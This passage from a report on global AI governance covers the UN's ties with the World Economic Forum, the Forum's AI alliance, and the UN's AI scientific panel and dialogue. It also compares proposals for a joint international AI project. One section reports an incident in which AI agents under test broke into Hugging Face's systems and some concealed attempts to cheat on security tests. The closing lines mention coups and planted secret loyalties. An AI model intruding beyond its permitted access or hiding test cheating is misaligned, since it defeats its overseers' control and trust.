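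The argument about money also lacks firm evidence. Stephen Browne, who worked in the UN's development system for more than 30 years, sees some benefits in the UN's ties with business, such as a better understanding of the UN among companies. But Inter Press Service quotes him as writing that nobody has rigorously evaluated the UN's multistakeholder partnerships, and that it isn't clear how much additional money they have raised. If a company's contribution only replaces what a government would have given, the UN has taken on a conflict of interest without gaining any additional money.

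The two sides disagree less about companies giving advice than the open letter suggests. Gleckman objects much less to companies lobbying governments or sharing expertise with them than to companies taking charge of solving a global problem. He suggests, among other remedies, an international convention with rules for multistakeholder groups working alongside the UN. As written, the 2019 framework provides only for consultation. The two sides disagree mostly about whether consultation turns into control over time, and past cases can provide some evidence.

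### What happened to nutrition policy

A case study by Flavio Luiz Schieck Valente, published with Gleckman's essay, examines how the redesign initiative's ideas were applied to food and nutrition. After the food crisis of 2007–08, a branch of the initiative proposed multistakeholder arrangements in this field. Valente considers the most developed result to be perhaps Scaling Up Nutrition, a coalition with 123 businesses as members. He traces the idea to the World Bank, which drew on Gates Foundation projects, and reports that staff in the UN Secretary-General's office promoted it intensely.

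The UN already had a Standing Committee on Nutrition to coordinate its work in this field. Valente says that the World Bank, the UN children's agency UNICEF and the governments of rich countries undermined the committee and then withdrew from it. In November 2014 a leak revealed that the heads of some UN agencies were trying to close it without consulting the UN's members.

If Valente's account is right, it supports Gleckman's fear that work can move from a UN body to a coalition without the UN's members deciding that it should. But Valente also reports that in 2015 companies tried and failed to increase their seats from one to four on an advisory group to the Committee on World Food Security, an intergovernmental body where civil society has a strong role. This suggests that a multilateral body can work with companies and still limit their power, as long as it controls the number of seats.

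Valente was secretary general of FIAN, the group that later started the open letter, so he is not a neutral witness. In his account, the idea for the coalition came from the World Bank, which gives the Forum a smaller part than its critics might like. He objects to the powders and fortified foods that companies supply, but these could help a malnourished child even if somebody profits from them. His case is decent evidence about who gained influence over nutrition policy, but he gives no figures on whether children were better fed as a result, so it shows very little about whether the policy worked.

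### The partnership in 2026

The framework has no end date, and neither side appears to have cancelled or replaced it. Since it was never binding, it is in force only as far as the two sides still act on it. The Forum still meets alongside the General Assembly, though it already did so before 2019. The Forum's co-chairs and chief executive didn't mention the framework in their statements for its 2026 annual report, and Brende, who signed the framework, has left the Forum. The annual reviews would show how much the partners still use the framework, if they published them.

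The Forum can also take part in UN work outside the framework. In January 2026 the United Arab Emirates, the host of that year's UN Water Conference, signed an agreement with the Forum in Davos to help prepare the conference. WAM's *UAE MOFA signs MOU with WEF to strengthen collaboration* (2026) reports that about 90% of investment in water comes from the public sector, and that the partners want to bring in more private money. They planned to begin with a session on water finance and investment.

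The partners have already decided to discuss the shortage of private money for water. More of it might well bring clean water to people who don't have it, but a convener closer to public water companies might have started with government budgets instead. Even if Guterres had granted every request in the letter about the framework, the Emirates could still have brought the Forum into this conference.

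The signatories also requested rules on conflicts of interest throughout the UN system, which would cover more of these cases. The strictest precedent is the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which Gleckman cites as a model for keeping companies out of policy-making altogether. That approach would suit AI badly because AI companies know more about their systems than anyone else, whereas health ministries don't need cigarette makers to tell them how to reduce smoking. A better rule for AI would let companies give evidence but require the UN to publish whom the companies met and what they asked for.

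## What the Forum does on AI

The Forum holds meetings about AI, publishes reports on it and advises governments and companies. It doesn't train frontier models, and nobody has to follow its recommendations. The paper *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) considers which existing body could become a global AI regulator. It rules out the Forum's technology centre because the centre isn't intergovernmental, but still calls it "an actor with major influence". This influence is hard to measure, but the Forum's centres, reports and meetings provide some evidence of it.

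### Centres in 18 countries

The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution takes its name from Klaus Schwab's phrase for the changes that AI, robotics and biotechnology are bringing. The Forum opened it in San Francisco in 2017 and soon added centres in Japan and India, according to the World Economic Forum's *Three New Centres for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Announced* (2025). *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) describes part of the Centre's early work as designing AI policies with governments and companies, then trying them out.

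Five affiliated centres joined the World Economic Forum's network in January 2026, according to its *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* (2026), and the Forum now counts 24 in 18 countries. It calls them independent, and they have very different hosts. Imperial College London hosts one of the new centres, and VivaTech, which runs a technology fair in Paris, hosts another. Two are in Abu Dhabi, at a university and a research institute. The fifth belongs to the government of Andhra Pradesh, an Indian state, whose voters can eventually remove the politicians responsible for it, a power Parisians don't have over VivaTech.

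Three of the five centres specialise in AI, and all three aim to spread its use. The World Economic Forum (2025) said the Paris centre would strengthen Europe's position as a global leader in AI, while the university in Abu Dhabi wants its centre to make its own region more competitive. The network is therefore helping several regions compete with each other. This is in slight tension with the Forum's emphasis on cooperation, although a hospital in Lyon can start using AI without making anyone in Abu Dhabi worse off.

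The clearest example of a centre changing a law is a sick leave reform in Serbia, which is unrelated to AI. Employees on sick leave used to carry paperwork between their doctor, their employer and the state health insurance fund. The Serbian centre coordinated the reform, which replaced the paper with a shared digital system, including the law that made the system mandatory. It consulted more than 500 people and organisations on the draft. The World Economic Forum estimates that employers save between 750 million and 1.8 billion dinars a year ($7.5 million to $18 million), but the range is wide and the Forum has an interest in the result.

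This use of influence seems fairly harmless, because Serbia's own institutions had to adopt the law and can repeal it. It also shows that a body without authority can do much of the work of lawmaking when a government lets it. A centre that did the same for an AI law would have considerable influence over which options legislators saw.

### From governance to adoption

The Forum's main AI initiative had a predecessor with broader leadership, the Global AI Action Alliance. The Forum launched it in 2021 with more than 100 organisations and $500,000 from a charitable foundation. According to VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum launches global alliance to speed adoption of trustworthy AI*, its steering committee included the head of IBM, the intergovernmental bodies OECD and UNESCO, and Sharan Burrow, general secretary of the International Trade Union Confederation.

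On 15 June 2023 the Forum launched the AI Governance Alliance, which concentrated on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. In *We must come together to ensure an AI future*, Jurgens, then head of the Forum's technology centre, argued that the Alliance was needed because proposals from the UN, the OECD and individual countries were promising but not enough for a technology spreading so quickly. The Alliance would combine companies' knowledge with governments' ability to regulate and civil society's aims. Its launch announcement (World Economic Forum, 2023) quoted supporters from Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM, but nobody from a government or a campaign group.

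The Alliance had three working groups. Safe Systems and Technologies dealt with how developers build and test models, Responsible Applications and Transformation with how organisations use them, and Resilient Governance and Regulation with laws and international cooperation. IBM and the consulting firm Accenture helped to produce the Alliance's papers as its "knowledge partners". TUM, the Munich university where one member is a dean, describes the Alliance as "led together with" the two companies. Both sell AI services, so they know the subject well and have a commercial interest in it.

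In May 2024, 118 members and guests met in San Francisco. The governance group proposed a global "sandbox" where countries could test and refine rules for AI together. The applications group stressed that industries need to govern themselves while the technology and the regulations are still changing. The World Economic Forum's *Shaping the future of artificial intelligence* reports both positions without explaining how they fit together.

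At that point the Alliance had more than 350 members from over 280 organisations. The World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance*, a later page, gives 603 members from more than 500 organisations. Another undated page, the World Economic Forum's *AI Global Alliance*, claims more than 1,200 members from over 600 organisations. The Alliance has clearly grown, but the totals don't show how many members work for companies. Two lists of names give a better idea:

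| Group | Business | Governments and international bodies | Universities and research institutes | Non-profits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering committee | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Governance working group, October 2024 | 48 | 20 | 21 | 17 | 106 |

A few members of the working group could be classified in more than one way, but business has the most members on any reasonable count. The steering committee matters more because its members advise on the Alliance's publications and review them. The World Economic Forum's *Our Partners* lists ten business members on the committee, including two from Google and one each from Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and IBM. The ministers come from Rwanda, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Nobody on the committee represents a trade union or a campaign group, so workers have less of a voice in the current alliance's leadership than they had in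 its predecessor's.

The initiative is now called the AI Global Alliance, and a newer unit, the Centre for AI Excellence, runs it. The name no longer includes the word "governance", and the stated aim is to drive "the global adoption of AI that is transparent, accountable, and aligned with societal needs". Two of its seven workstreams deal mainly with regulation or the safety of advanced systems. The other five cover subjects such as energy, national competitiveness and "AI-first" companies, and include a programme that recognises businesses for using AI well.

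The reports have changed in the same direction. According to the World Economic Forum's timeline, the Alliance published seven in the first half of 2026, including *Proof over Promise: Insights on Real-World AI Adoption*. None has "governance" or "regulation" in its title, although one is about authorising AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and another proposes a framework for keeping a country's data abroad. The companies on the steering committee may have wanted this change, and the governments may have too, since ministers also want their countries to benefit from AI.

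### A report on how governments should regulate

The governance group's most substantial product is *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (2024), a white paper for policymakers. It begins by advising governments to check how their existing laws on privacy, copyright, consumer protection and competition apply to AI, and where those laws conflict, before writing new ones. For example, data protection law requires a bank to collect as little personal data as possible, but rules against money laundering require it to investigate its clients thoroughly. A bank that uses generative AI for these investigations needs to know how regulators expect it to satisfy both.

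The next recommendations concern organizations outside government. The paper suggests offering tax incentives and grants to companies with responsible AI practices, and giving them preference in public procurement. Universities would get data and computing power for research, and civil society groups would get money and training to assess AI's effects for themselves. Finally, it says governments should prepare for later developments by training officials, watching for new risks and cooperating with each other, including on treaties or other norms to prohibit certain kinds of AI research and use.

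Much of this would suit companies, especially the incentives and the advice to look at old laws before passing new ones, but other parts would place demands on them. The paper recommends that governments require that people can trace an AI system's output to its origins, and that they encourage continuing independent audits. It acknowledges that what is good for the market "may not always align with public interest outcomes". It gives arguments for and against countries having a central AI agency, including the risk that industry would capture one, and reports that many people prefer a council that advises existing regulators.

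Two of the three lead authors worked for Accenture and the third for the Forum. Seven more Accenture employees contributed, including the company's chief corporate and government affairs officer and a government relations manager. Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, was a Forum trustee. A consulting firm has reason to favor a system in which companies need help to understand many overlapping rules, though none of this makes the advice wrong.

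The 106 members of the working group commented on drafts. They included people who don't speak for industry, such as Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, and Simon Chesterman, the scholar who complained about the word "we". The paper thanks them for "critical input" but doesn't record what they criticised or whether the drafts changed in response.

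The paper describes the weaknesses of consultations like its own well. Governments and companies often include civil society groups too late, in small numbers and with little influence over decisions. The paper recommends parity between sectors, but non-profits made up 17 of the 106 members. It also suggests term limits on advisory boards to reduce undue influence, a rule the Forum's own trustees have not been following.

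The Forum states that it endorsed the process behind the paper, but that the results don't necessarily represent its views or those of its members and partners. The paper also states that the opinions in it may not be those of the people and organisations who took part. Such disclaimers are common and protect contributors who disagreed with something, but they also make it hard for a minister who followed bad advice from the paper to find anyone who has to answer for it.

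No law, technical standard or procurement rule is known to have adopted the paper's recommendations. CEDA, an Australian policy institute, published an article presenting the paper as a help to policymakers, but this only publicised it. The Alliance's timeline lists publications and meetings but no resulting rules. The lack of known adoption is weak evidence that the paper had no effect, because much of its advice is general enough that a government could have found it elsewhere, and the 20 officials in the working group could have used its ideas in their own work without citing it.

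Influence could also spread through the Forum's habit of recommending its own work. In January 2024 the Alliance published three briefing papers, described in the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Calls for Inclusive Access to Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). One set out the Presidio AI Framework, which divides responsibility for a model's risks among the organisations that build, adapt and use it. IBM was a knowledge partner for the series. Nine months later, the governance paper recommended that governments consider existing frameworks and encourage companies to adopt them. Its two examples were Presidio and a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency. A reader might easily assume the two have equal standing, although Presidio came from an alliance with ten business people on its 15-member steering committee.

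### AI at Davos

The Forum is better known for its annual meeting, where the heads of AI companies meet politicians who could regulate them. News Ghana's *Record 400 World Leaders to Attend Davos Annual Meeting 2026* lists the people the Forum expected in January 2026, including Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sarah Friar of OpenAI. Donald Trump was due to bring his AI adviser, David Sacks, and China was sending Vice Premier He Lifeng. Yoshua Bengio, who has warned about catastrophic risks, was also on the list. About 1,700 of the nearly 3,000 participants were from business, and close to 200 were from civil society.

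AI governance was a central subject of the programme, according to Business Today. Other sessions dealt with AI skills, AI's effect on energy networks, and the cultural, institutional and trust barriers that slow the adoption of new technology. Calling distrust a barrier assumes that people should get past it. A union might say that its members have good reason to distrust a system, and that the employer should fix it or do without it. Participants could still raise this objection, and CBS News' *What to know about this week's annual World Economic Forum meeting* (2026) expected labour leaders and advocacy groups to warn about jobs while executives discussed efficiency and profits.

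The meeting doesn't seem to have produced any agreement on AI. In the annual report published in September 2026, the World Economic Forum's co-chairs list AI governance among the subjects it had "convened discussions on", but mention no decision. Bringing people together doesn't guarantee civil discussion either, as The National reports that Christine Lagarde walked out of a dinner speech in which the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sharply criticised Europe.

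The Forum also meets every summer in China, which gives it access to both countries with the most advanced AI industries. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *2026 Summer Davos highlights innovation, sustainability, cooperation* (2026) that more than 1,700 people from over 90 countries would attend the June meeting in Dalian. AI and robotics appeared throughout the agenda. It included one session on personal AI agents, companies with a single employee, and humanoid robots in factories, and others on unequal access to AI, privacy and security. Xinhua presented the event partly as a showcase for Chinese industry, much as American executives use Davos to promote their own companies.

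The next meeting in Davos runs from 18 to 22 January 2027 under the theme "Deliberate Conversations on the Future". The organisers expect officials from more than 100 governments and people from 1,000 companies and other organisations. The Tribune's *AI, jobs and geopolitical tensions to dominate World Economic Forums Davos 2027* lists the five priorities: people, technology, growth, planet and geoeconomics. AI comes up under several of them, and participants will discuss how to retrain workers whose jobs AI changes, how choices about developing and governing it determine who benefits, and how to turn its demand for electricity into a source of growth.

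The electricity question presupposes that the demand will be met, although a town with an overloaded grid might prefer to discuss whether to allow another data centre. The preview also doesn't mention slowing AI development, which Amodei had been urging since September. A preview leaves out most of the programme, so the subject may well come up in January.

### Rivals talking or companies setting the agenda

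On a charitable reading, the Forum gives people who wouldn't otherwise talk a chance to do so. Trump's AI adviser and a Chinese vice premier could attend the same meeting in January without either government proposing a summit. If they or their staff got to know each other, that might help when an AI accident in one country affected the other. Companies that compete for customers can also share what they know about safety.

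Small countries have more to gain from the Alliance than large ones. Paula Ingabire, the Rwandan minister on its steering committee, said in the January 2024 announcement that she joined so that her region wouldn't have to "play catch up" on AI governance. Rwanda can't summon Google's president of global affairs to a hearing as the US Congress can, but Ingabire sits on a committee with him. The Alliance's papers also repeatedly discuss poorer countries' lack of data and computing power, which its richest members had little commercial reason to raise.

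Critics would answer that the companies facing regulation are helping to decide what it is about. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research problems, warns in general terms that the power of large AI companies may get in the way of effective governance. It also notes that the large majority of AI researchers have received money from big technology companies. The academics in the Alliance may therefore counterbalance the companies less than their numbers suggest, though a past grant does not prove that someone will defend the donor.

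*Democratising AI* (2023) makes the related point that people who take part in participatory AI governance generally select themselves, so their conclusions may have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. This applies to campaigners as much as to executives. Adding ten charities to the steering committee would bring in more points of view, but nobody would have elected the charities.

The evidence for agenda-setting is strongest in the Alliance. Companies hold two thirds of the seats on the committee that reviews its work, Accenture staff made up most of the lead authors on its main paper about regulation, and its stated purpose has moved from governing AI to getting people to use it. But there is little sign that this got companies what they wanted from governments. The European Union's binding AI Act came into force during the Alliance's second year. Companies can also lobby directly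 to weaken a law, which probably works better than publishing a white paper.

Davos is closer to the friendly interpretation, because people with opposing interests attend and nobody has to agree on a text. But as at the Forum's meetings in New York, executives probably get much more of politicians' time than campaigners do.

The Forum's governance paper names its authors and working group members, but the Forum does not disclose what each partner pays. It could make the Alliance's work much easier to judge, without excluding any company, by also publishing the steering committee's comments on each draft and the changes that followed. If Google or OpenAI had asked for a passage on audits to be softened, readers could then decide whether the request was reasonable.

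## The United Nations' AI bodies and plans for a joint AI project

Rwanda has a seat and a vote in the UN General Assembly by right, like the other 192 member states, whereas it has a place on the steering committee of the Forum's AI alliance because the Forum gave one to a Rwandan minister. That right matters because most countries have had little part in making international rules for AI. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven rich democracies of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred states had joined none.

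On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies that answer to all its members. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence about AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss how to respond. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both to the non-military uses of AI.

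### Who chose the scientists

The panel's 40 members serve for three years and speak for themselves rather than for their governments. The resolution asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to publish an open call with criteria and to consider member states' nominees. He then recommended 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. The list had to balance regions and genders, exclude UN employees, and include no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

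Guterres therefore did most of the choosing. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so a government that objected to one expert couldn't reject that person alone. Ukraine, for example, supported the panel but abstained because it had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank.

The General Assembly voted on the panel's appointments on 12 February 2026 because the United States asked for a vote, whereas the founding resolution had passed without one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, about three fifths of the membership. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 members didn't record a position. The Republic reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia supported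 the panel.

The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technology. This is an odd complaint, since Global Issues' *Putting humans at the centre* (2026) explains that the panel sets no rules, enforces no standards and prescribes no policy. But governments could still, for example, cite its findings to justify rules for American companies, and the United States may have had this in mind.

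### Whether the panel is independent

The resolution requires candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and appointed members to keep their disclosures up to date, but it doesn't require anyone to publish them. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complain that the panel's first report contained no declarations of members' interests. The report named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that originated in technology wealth) but gave no amounts or conditions. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so at least one of these critics wanted it to exist.

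Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Four people can't control a panel of 40, and a panel with nobody from industry would know less about the newest systems. But if one of the four drafted a passage on how well companies test their own models, readers would want to know who employed that person and whether colleagues without such ties had checked the passage. The European Medicines Agency lets the public search its experts' disclosures, and the panel could do the same.

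Governments agreed fairly easily that the panel should be independent of technology companies, but they argued much more about its independence from governments. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, reports that this bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides couldn't agree on detailed rules, so they passed a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own.

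Governments set the rules of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and approve the summary of each report line by line, which gives them a reason to accept the result but also lets them weaken it. IPCC reports take six to seven years. The UN's AI panel, by contrast, was appointed less than five months before it published its first report, in which it stated that its members had full discretion over the content.

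The panel's freedom makes it harder for outsiders to know how it settles disagreements. In February, Britain's representative asked the members to agree on how they would write reports and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. Tucker and colleagues found no description of these procedures in the July report, which says only that it represents a broad consensus and that members needn't endorse every point. Governments reading the report therefore can't tell how many members disagreed about a particular risk.

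Even so, the panel is more accountable than the Forum's alliance. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, report to the Assembly up to twice a year and hear the views of member states. The Assembly will review the panel in the session that begins in September 2027 and can decide whether to continue it. These arrangements roughly meet Bovens's conditions of information, debate and possible consequences. But ending the panel would penalize all its members, and the resolution has no procedure for removing a single member who hides a conflict of interest.

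### What the panel has produced

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. The panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China 15%. It finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence before they act but may get it too late to act.

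A report like this is most useful to governments that can't test models themselves. A health minister in a small country may otherwise learn about an AI system mainly from the company selling it. But the panel reviews existing research, much of it from the same companies. Tucker and colleagues point out that the report warns about developers assessing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers for its claims about what AI can do. The panel can't easily avoid this, because the resolution gives it no right to inspect a model or a company's records.

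The panel's first thematic brief, on 21 September, dealt with an incident from that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some concealed attempts to cheat on security tests, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

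*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's announcement of the brief, lists three conditions for losing control of AI. A system needs a goal its makers didn't intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that lets it do so. All three were present in this case, outside a laboratory. The brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it warns against taking the uncertainty as reassurance.

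The panel released the brief unedited so that it would be ready when world leaders met in New York. An IPCC-style report on the incident might have arrived only after several more generations of AI. But Oweke notes that thematic briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, so the panel risks its reputation each time it responds this quickly.

### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. By either count, far more governments were present than at any meeting of the Forum's AI alliance.

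Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue, had hoped it would spark "AI's San Francisco moment", in words quoted by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. He was referring to the conference of 1945 at which governments founded the UN. What came out of Geneva was a summary by the co-chairs, with four areas of "emerging convergence", described in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

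- AI could do much for development, as long as countries build the capacity to use it and weigh the risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Human rights need protection throughout the life of an AI system, especially those of children.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Almost any government could accept these statements, because none requires a company to change a model or a rich country to pay for a poor country's computers. In fairness to the co-chairs, under the resolution the Dialogue only had to discuss such matters. It meets for at most two days a year, and a treaty would take years to negotiate.

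The next meeting, in New York in May 2027, has a slightly harder task. Its co-chairs will consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. Companies and campaign groups can contribute, but the agreement will be among governments. A coalition of the kind the Forum proposed in 2010 would have let companies join the agreement too.

### The company heads at the Security Council

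The Assembly can't compel its members to regulate AI, since its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. The Security Council, which has 15 members and deals with threats to peace, can impose binding decisions on every UN member. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France are permanent members of the Council, and each can veto a decision.

On 23 September 2026 the Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Bengio. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that labs in San Francisco can't make the most important decisions alone, and that governments accountable to their people must help shape them. He also rejected part of the argument for giving AI to good actors, warning that anyone who believes they are AI's only trustworthy steward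 could use that belief "to justify almost anything else", according to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council on Risks* (2026).

Amodei asked for more specific measures: agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify the results, and international reporting of serious accidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes his promise that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, and Bengio's answer that the race between companies "is the product of choices".

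Company heads rarely ask an international body for rules, and outsiders can hold them to what they said. But they risked little by asking, because the American government had already made clear that it would oppose a global regulator, and it could veto any attempt by the Council to create one. The day before the briefing, Donald Trump had told the Assembly that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. His adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council that countries should build their own expertise and share good practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, while his government was separately discussing an AI warning system with Washington.

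News reports of the briefing mention no decision. Some of Amodei's requests don't need one. For example, companies could already report accidents to the panel voluntarily. Verification is much harder to arrange without governments, because inspectors need a legal right to enter data centres.

The Council would have been a questionable choice to make global AI rules even if its members had agreed. Commenting on an earlier debate on AI, the Stimson Center observed that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. No African or Latin American country has a permanent seat, and neither does India.

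### Whether one state, one vote is representative

Every state has one vote in the Assembly, which makes it look fairer than the Council, but states' populations differ greatly. Tuvalu, the smallest member, has about 10,000 people, and India, the largest, has about 1.45 billion, so a resident of Tuvalu has about 145,000 times as large a share of a vote as a resident of India.

Each member of the General Assembly has one vote, so the 97 smallest of its 193 members could form a simple majority with well under 5% of the world's population. India and China together have about 35% of the population but only two votes. The Assembly requires a two-thirds majority for important questions, which helps a little, and small states don't usually vote as a bloc against large ones. In the vote on the panel, the United States and Paraguay represented only about 4% of the world's people, so counting people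 instead of states would hardly have helped them unless many of the absent governments had voted the same way.

Equal votes are defensible. Tuvalu is a separate political community with its own laws, and it could never affect an outcome if votes were weighted by population. Equal votes also partly offset the influence that powerful countries have outside the Assembly through trade, armies and, in this case, computing power. And since the Assembly mostly makes recommendations, a coalition of tiny states can't force India to do anything.

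Another problem is that a government's delegate represents its people only weakly if they couldn't choose the government. How many people this applies to depends on what counts as a free election. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, puts about two fifths of the world's population in countries that are "not free". The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg uses a stricter standard. Its 2025 report counts 72% of people as living in autocracies, including countries whose multiparty elections it doesn't consider free and fair.

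India, which has about 18% of the world's people, accounts for much of the gap. V-Dem classifies it as an autocracy with elections, although its national governments have repeatedly lost power at the polls. If V-Dem did not count India as an autocracy, its figure would fall to about 54%. Depending on the measure, between two fifths and three quarters of the world's people are represented at the UN by a government that was not freely elected.

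Weighting votes by population would correct the first problem but make this one worse. China's government, which its citizens can't vote out, would go from half a percent of the votes to about 17%. Giving votes only to democracies would avoid that, but it would exclude billions of people who didn't choose to live under other governments and whom AI will also affect. Buchanan and Keohane would accept neither arrangement by itself, since they want democracies to support a global institution but don't consider that support sufficient.

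The panel's membership has a milder version of the same problem. Its 40 members come from 37 countries. India has one member, and so does Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has fewer than 50,000 people. The EU and Britain together have 11 members and about 6% of the world's population. The members are scientists and don't vote on anyone's behalf, so the number from each country matters less than it would for delegates. Still, a researcher from Lagos may think to ask how a model performs in Yoruba, a question that a colleague from Paris could easily overlook.

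The Assembly therefore represents governments more inclusively than the Forum does, but it isn't a parliament of the world's people. That may be enough for appointing scientists or arranging a discussion, since nobody has to obey the result, but it would be a weaker basis for deciding who controls the most powerful AI.

### One project for the whole world

On the day of the panel's brief, 22 countries declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". dpa-AFX reports that Guterres pointed to a call for states to consider a new international institution, which would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI reached certain capabilities. That institution would make rules for AI systems built by others, whereas some researchers want an international body to build the systems itself, so that no single company or country controls them.

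Chesterman lists the physics laboratory CERN among the popular models for an international AI body. European governments founded it in 1954 because none of them could easily afford its large machines alone. Richer members pay more, but each member state has one vote on the governing council, so Estonia has the same vote as Germany. CERN does no military work and has to make its results public.

An AI centre could copy CERN's voting rule but probably not its openness, because bad actors could do much more harm with a published model than with a measurement of the Higgs boson. The centre would have to keep its strongest models to itself, and its council would decide who could use them. Members could leave, as Spain left CERN in 1969 before returning in 1983. Unlike a particle accelerator, a model can be copied onto a few hard drives, so a departing country might take one with it if its staff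 had access.

Intelsat is a model for countries that expect to make money from the project. The United States and other governments set it up in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members invested roughly in proportion to their use of the system, and their votes on its board depended on their investment. Comsat, the American member, began with about 61% of the votes, but agreements that took effect in 1973 capped any member at 40%. Major decisions then required either at least four board members with two thirds of the votes or nearly the whole board, whatever their share of the votes. The Americans could no longer decide anything alone, and they could block a major decision only if a few other members also failed to support it.

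An AI consortium on this model would own its systems jointly, sell access to them and share the proceeds. If investment, and therefore votes, followed present computing power, the United States would start with 75% of the votes and China with 15%. All other countries, with nearly four fifths of the world's people, would share the remaining 10%. A cap like Intelsat's would reduce the American share, but Nigeria would still have very little say. Members of Intelsat could withdraw, and countries could choose not to join. The Soviet Union stayed out and helped create a rival network, Intersputnik.

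Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a much stricter plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), in which one international consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Member countries would enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development by anyone else and share the benefits of the consortium's work fairly among themselves. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as one that reads X-rays. The three authors acknowledge that they don't consider whether such a moratorium is politically feasible or exactly how governments would enforce it.

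| Model | Who holds the votes | Who holds the strongest AI | Who could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research centre like CERN | Member states, with one vote each | The centre, alongside any company that still builds its own | Any member, which could then start or join another project |
| Consortium like Intelsat | Members, in proportion to investment, up to a cap | The consortium, which sells access, alongside any rivals | Any member, which could then back a rival |
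| Exclusive project | Member states, by a formula they would have to negotiate | The project alone | A member could withdraw, but the moratorium would fail if it then built its own |

In all three cases, the legal owners might not have physical control. If the computers were in Texas, the American government could seize them regardless of the voting rules. Members could divide the equipment between countries, or encrypt the model so that several governments had to provide a key before anyone could run it, though this would make the work slower and more expensive.

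The voting rule also affects who would join. A country with three quarters of the leading computing power has little reason to accept one vote among dozens, and the American government opposes even a global regulator. Weighted votes might persuade it to join, but would give poorer countries less reason to regard the project as theirs. Chesterman recalls that when governments discussed global AI institutions at a UN summit in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. He adds that major international institutions have tended to follow disasters, as the UN followed the Second World War. The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed many people, but it was not a disaster on that scale.

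If governments did agree, a single project would remove many of the checks that exist now, however imperfect. When several companies have strong models, outsiders can compare their claims, customers can switch, and one company's researchers may discover a flaw that another overlooked or hid. Nobody outside an exclusive project would have comparable ability. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn of coups by small groups with sole access to the best AI, and an exclusive project would create that sole access by law. An insider who wanted to plant a secret loyalty would also need to corrupt only one model.

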